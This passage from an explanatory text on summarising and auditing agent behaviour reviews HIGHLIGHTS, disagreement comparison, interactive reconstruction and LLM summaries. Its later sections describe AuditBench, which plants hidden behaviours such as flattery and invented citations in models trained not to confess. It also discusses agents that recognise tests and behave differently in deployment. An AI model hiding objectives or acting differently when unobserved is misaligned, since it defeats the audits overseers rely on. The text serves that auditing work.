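Researchers were summarising agents with short video clips before anyone proposed sheets like this. The best-known method is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. It selects moments when the agent's choice matters most. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the original formula for the importance of a state $s$:

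$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action $a$ now and then carries on as usual. Suppose the car's estimates are 9 for passing on the left, 8 for staying behind the truck and −50 for steering into the barrier. The importance is then 9 − (−50) = 59, even though the car rates passing and staying almost equally. On a road with a barrier, nearly every state would get a high importance for the same reason.

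Septon and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Pacman, where the agent has several redundant actions whose values are always low. They replaced the worst action in the formula with the second best. The same change would give the car an importance of 1.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent, picks the most important states and makes a clip around each. In the study by Septon and colleagues, a clip included ten states on either side of the chosen one. HIGHLIGHTS could produce clips that all show nearly the same moment, so a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV skips states too similar to those already selected.

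Unlike codes, clips don't require a second model or invented names. But five clips chosen for their importance don't show how often the behaviour in them occurs or what the other runs look like. The selection also depends on the agent's own estimates. If the car values the hard shoulder as highly as the left lane, the gap between its two best actions is zero, so the second-best formula assigns that moment no importance.

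HIGHLIGHTS clips are not always better than random ones, even for people who only want to know an agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues showed participants either HIGHLIGHTS clips or random clips and asked which of two things each agent gave more weight to, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane. Other participants saw still images of selected states, each with a bar chart of the agent's expected reward of each kind. The analysis covered 159 people for Pacman and 127 for a driving simulator. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped significantly in Pacman but made no clear difference in the driving simulator. In both, people who saw stills with charts did better than people who saw clips, but the charts require an agent trained to estimate each kind of reward separately.

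Random clips also have a use that selected clips lack, because the proportions in a large enough random sample estimate the true frequencies.

### Comparing two agents

A reviewer often wants to know how a new version of an agent differs from the old one, but separate sets of clips can be misleading. Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So* that two capable agents are likely to consider the same states important and take the same action in them. Their clips then look alike even if the agents act differently in many other states.

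The algorithm compares two agents by looking for states where they disagree. One agent, the Leader, plays the game while the algorithm checks what the other, the Disagreer, would do in each state. When their choices differ, the algorithm lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps, records the result, and returns to the state where they disagreed. The agents then swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game come up.

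There are usually far too many disagreements to watch, so the algorithm ranks them by how much they matter. It rescales each agent's values to a common range and adds the two agents' values for a state to get $V(s)$. If the agents reach states $s_L$ and $s_D$ a fixed number of steps after the split, the importance of the disagreement is

$$\big|V(s_L) - V(s_D)\big|.$$

The score for a difference between two agents is high when both agents assign a high value to one outcome and a low value to the other. It is low when the two paths soon meet again, as in Amitai and Amir's example of two cars that overtake on different sides. This ranking makes sense if only reward matters. But where the law forbids overtaking on the right, it would place the difference that a reviewer most needs to see near the bottom.

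The algorithm also makes both agents always take the action they value most. A policy that chose at random which side to overtake on would then show only one way of overtaking, so the method is unsuitable for finding behavioural modes within one policy.

There is good evidence, though, that reviewers can use a summary to pick the better of two agents. Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare three agents that play Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw disagreements between the agents chose correctly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, and the difference was significant for all three pairs. A single HIGHLIGHTS clip, in which the best agent hopped between logs and looked indecisive, put some people off.

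A second experiment asked 45 people which of two driving agents showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. Disagreements did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents, mainly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of one agent happened to show it in the bottom lane. Disagreements did somewhat worse on a question about the other pair, though not significantly.

A reviewer can start the old and new versions of an agent in the same situations, use one encoder to assign codes to all the runs, and compare how often each code appears. If the encoder distinguishes left passes from right passes, the counts would show a change from one to the other regardless of its effect on reward. The reviewer should also compare the share of unexplained runs in each version, because the new version may do something that the old codes don't cover.

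### Summaries that suit one reader and not another

A person may not be able to work out an agent's behaviour from a summary, even if a decoder can do so accurately. Lage and colleagues designed summaries for two kinds of simulated reader, one that copies the action from similar examples and one that infers the agent's goals. They then tested with people whether this distinction matters outside simulations.

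In the drug-treatment task, participants saw patients' test results with the agent's chosen treatments, then predicted its choices in nine new cases. Most (78%) described comparing each case with similar examples, and only one participant described inferring a goal. Participants predicted 45% of choices correctly with the summary designed for comparison and 33% with the one designed for inferring goals, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A summary can therefore work poorly for people just because its designers were wrong about how people would use it.

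The effect did not appear in the other task, in which an agent moves across coloured tiles. Accuracy there was 38% with one summary and 37% with the other. More participants described inferring goals (27%) than comparing examples (15%), and those who inferred goals got 66% right, against 27% for those who compared examples. But these groups had only 20 and 11 members, who chose their own approach, so the people who inferred goals may have been better at the task anyway.

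In both tasks, simulated readers with a matching summary got between 67% and 100% right, and people did much worse. Some participants decided the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to colour. An audit sheet can serve both kinds of reader by listing examples alongside conditions, which takes little extra effort.

### Rebuilding examples by adjusting the code

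Another way to test whether people understand a code is to let them use it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people a slider for each number in a code and showed them a target alongside the image or curve that the decoder produced from the current settings. People were asked to move the sliders until the two nearly matched.

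The first study had 90 participants, 30 of whom did this task with simple shapes or curves. The other 60 answered a quiz about the same codes. The second study had 105 participants and used handwritten digits. Each code in the table consists of five numbers or, for the digit model trained with labels, five sliders and a choice of digit. "True factors" are the known properties that define each shape or curve, such as a shape's size and position.

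| Data | Code | Machine's reconstruction error | Targets people matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 6.5 | 15% |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 8.1 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 8.9 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.6 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 3.3 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 0.0 | 83% |
| Digits | Autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% |
| Digits | Variational autoencoder | 16.2 | 40% |
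| Digits | Model trained with digit labels | 20.8 | 73% |

For shapes and digits, the code with the lowest machine error was the hardest for people to use. The digit results probably understate how hard the worst codes were to use, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched none of the seven targets.

The quiz was much less informative. It asked whether one number in the code behind an image or curve was low, medium or high, with examples of each for comparison. In one version with curves, people got 81% right for the autoencoder, whose numbers had no clear meaning, and 65% for the true factors. In a small pilot study, participants who thought aloud said they matched the pictures by eye without trying to understand the numbers. A reviewer could likewise answer multiple-choice questions about an audit summary correctly without understanding it.

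Ross and colleagues did not test agents, but their task would transfer easily. A reviewer could watch a recorded run and try to set the code so that the decoder's car does the same. With only three codes, anyone can succeed by trying them all, so only the first choice should count. MOHBA's codes, with four or eight numbers each, would suit sliders better, though Ross and colleagues warn that many tens of sliders may be overwhelming.

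### Written summaries and summaries of teams

Text is easier to read than sliders or clips. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a program turned 50 runs of an agent in a small grid world into written descriptions of what it saw and did. A language model then summarised the agent's policy. Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text was better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding the agent.

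Participants saw three videos and one summary, as text or clips, and had to pick the video of the agent that the summary described. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips on any of the three questions, but people with the text were significantly more confident on one of them.

Participants also praised the text for explaining why the agent acted as it did. One said the agent sometimes turned corners for no visible reason and the summary explained why. But the language model had received only observations, actions and rewards, so any motive in the summary was the model's own interpretation. Reviewers should treat such explanations as hypotheses.

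Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries' content. The summaries included about 81% of the points in the students' own descriptions, and the students confirmed about 82% of the summaries' points, with half credit for partial matches. One apparent invention was that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which no student had seen. The students had watched only about two minutes of video per agent, so they may have rejected some true statements about rarer behaviour.

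A summary of a team of agents needs to show who does what and in which order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises each run as a diagram in which every task is a point labelled with the agents that completed it. An arrow between two tasks means that one came before the other, and there is no arrow where the agents' separate records do not establish the order.

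In one study, 20 people answered questions such as whether a robot could complete a task, or whether one task always had to come first. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with summaries made from these diagrams and 3.1 with separate flowcharts for each agent. This is a large effect (0.96 standard deviations) from a small sample. Part of it could come from the presentation, because participants saw the diagrams as tables and lists of rules. They rated the diagram-based summaries as slightly more complete but otherwise no better. Across these studies, ratings are a poor guide to how much a summary helps.

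The interface displayed only the three most frequent plans from 100 runs. In the largest rescue scenario that Boggess and colleagues simulated, with nine agents and seven tasks, all 100 runs had different diagrams, so the top three would have covered only 3% of the runs. Any summary of this kind should state the percentage of runs it covers.

### Testing a summary before relying on it

The simplest test is to regenerate unseen runs from their codes. Before training, the reviewer sets aside some runs, preferably all those from certain roads. After training, the reviewer encodes and decodes these runs, counts how often the decoder's car does the same as the recorded one, and compares the result with that of the same decoder given random codes. A good result shows that the codes retain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, but not that anyone could have predicted it, because each code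 is computed from a run that has already happened.

A harder test is to predict what the agent will do in new situations. Reviewers read the summary, look at the start of a new run, and give a probability for each possible behaviour. The penalty is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the reviewer gave to what the car then did. Under the invented sheet, someone who always quoted the overall frequencies would average 1.34 bits per run, and taking the left lane into account as well would reduce that to 0.75. A reviewer who averages more than 1.34 has gained nothing from the sheet, as happened with many of the people who read hypotheses about the Diplomacy agent. These targets apply only to runs from the same mix of traffic. To learn whether the summary helps in rain or behind two trucks, the reviewer needs to compare the results with those of a second group who spend the same time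 on random clips.

A reviewer can test how well the summary covers rare behaviour by having known examples added to the record before training. For instance, one, four, sixteen and then sixty-four hard-shoulder runs could be added to the 4,000. The reviewer then checks how many it takes for them to appear among the unexplained runs, and how many for them to get their own code. This gives a detection limit, which belongs on the sheet next to the number of runs. The limit applies to behaviours about as distinctive as the planted one and is a poor guide to subtler ones.

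### Finding behaviour that someone planted

The most demanding test checks the whole process, including the reader. One team trains an agent to do something undesirable, and another tries to discover what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) audited a language model with a hidden objective this way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a country.

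Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained two versions on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the studied model and use one extra tool at a time. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used an additional model to write many varied openings for the studied model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents, and it nearly vanished for models trained on conversations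 with the stronger method against confessing. A test that plants behaviours using only one training method can therefore make an audit look far better than it is.

One of the tools resembles an audit summary. A program called Petri held conversations with each model, starting from 106 scenarios, and kept the 50 transcripts that looked most concerning or bizarre. The auditor could read a summary of each. With this tool, the auditor succeeded 30.9% of the time, slightly less often than with chat alone.

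The summaries helped with some behaviours but not others. For models that deferred too readily to users, the auditor succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries and 17 with chat. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 with the summaries and 60 with chat. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to Petri's standard scenarios, many of which give the model a chance to sabotage. As with HIGHLIGHTS, selecting the most striking moments can leave out how the agent behaves in ordinary ones.

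Sparse autoencoder features helped the auditor little with any type of model. The tool listed the most active features on 50 general questions, which may not have triggered behaviours that depend on a particular topic. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the auditor. The auditor used them too little, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a correct guess. A test of an audit summary should therefore record separately whether the planted behaviour is in the summary and whether the reader finds it.

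AuditBench does not include behaviour codes, but a reviewer could test them in much the same way. The test should also include summaries of agents with nothing planted in them, to show how often readers raise false alarms. Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones is generous, and in practice a reviewer who raises nine false alarms for every true one will soon lose credibility.

### Behaviour that appears only in deployment

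Passing all four tests would still leave one gap. Suppose two policies, $A$ and $B$, act identically in every state that the test runs can reach:

$$\pi_A(a \mid s) = \pi_B(a \mid s) \quad \text{for all } s \in S_{\text{test}}.$$

Every test run in the same simulator is then equally likely under both policies, so anything computed from the records of those runs has the same distribution. No set of codes can distinguish the two policies, however good the encoder is. In the terms of Cherep and colleagues, a function $B$ of the runs can identify a property only if the property affects the runs.

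If a behaviour never occurs in 4,000 test runs, its rate under test conditions is probably below 0.075%, but its rate in real use could be higher. For example, the car might use the hard shoulder only in fog, when none of the tests include fog. If 2% of real journeys take place in fog, the behaviour could occur in up to 2% of real journeys, and another million test runs in clear weather would not lower that figure. An agent that can recognise a test, as Claude Opus 4.6 may sometimes do, could also behave differently in real use, even in the same weather.

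Reviewers can narrow the gap by testing in more varied and realistic conditions, or by steering the policy towards behaviour that the tests did not bring out. They can also apply the codes to records from real use and watch the share of runs that no code explains. If the car began to use the hard shoulder on every foggy journey, that share would rise from 0.6% to about 2.6%. Reviewers would learn of this only after it had happened on real roads, and only if the decoder did not misclassify those runs as ordinary passes.
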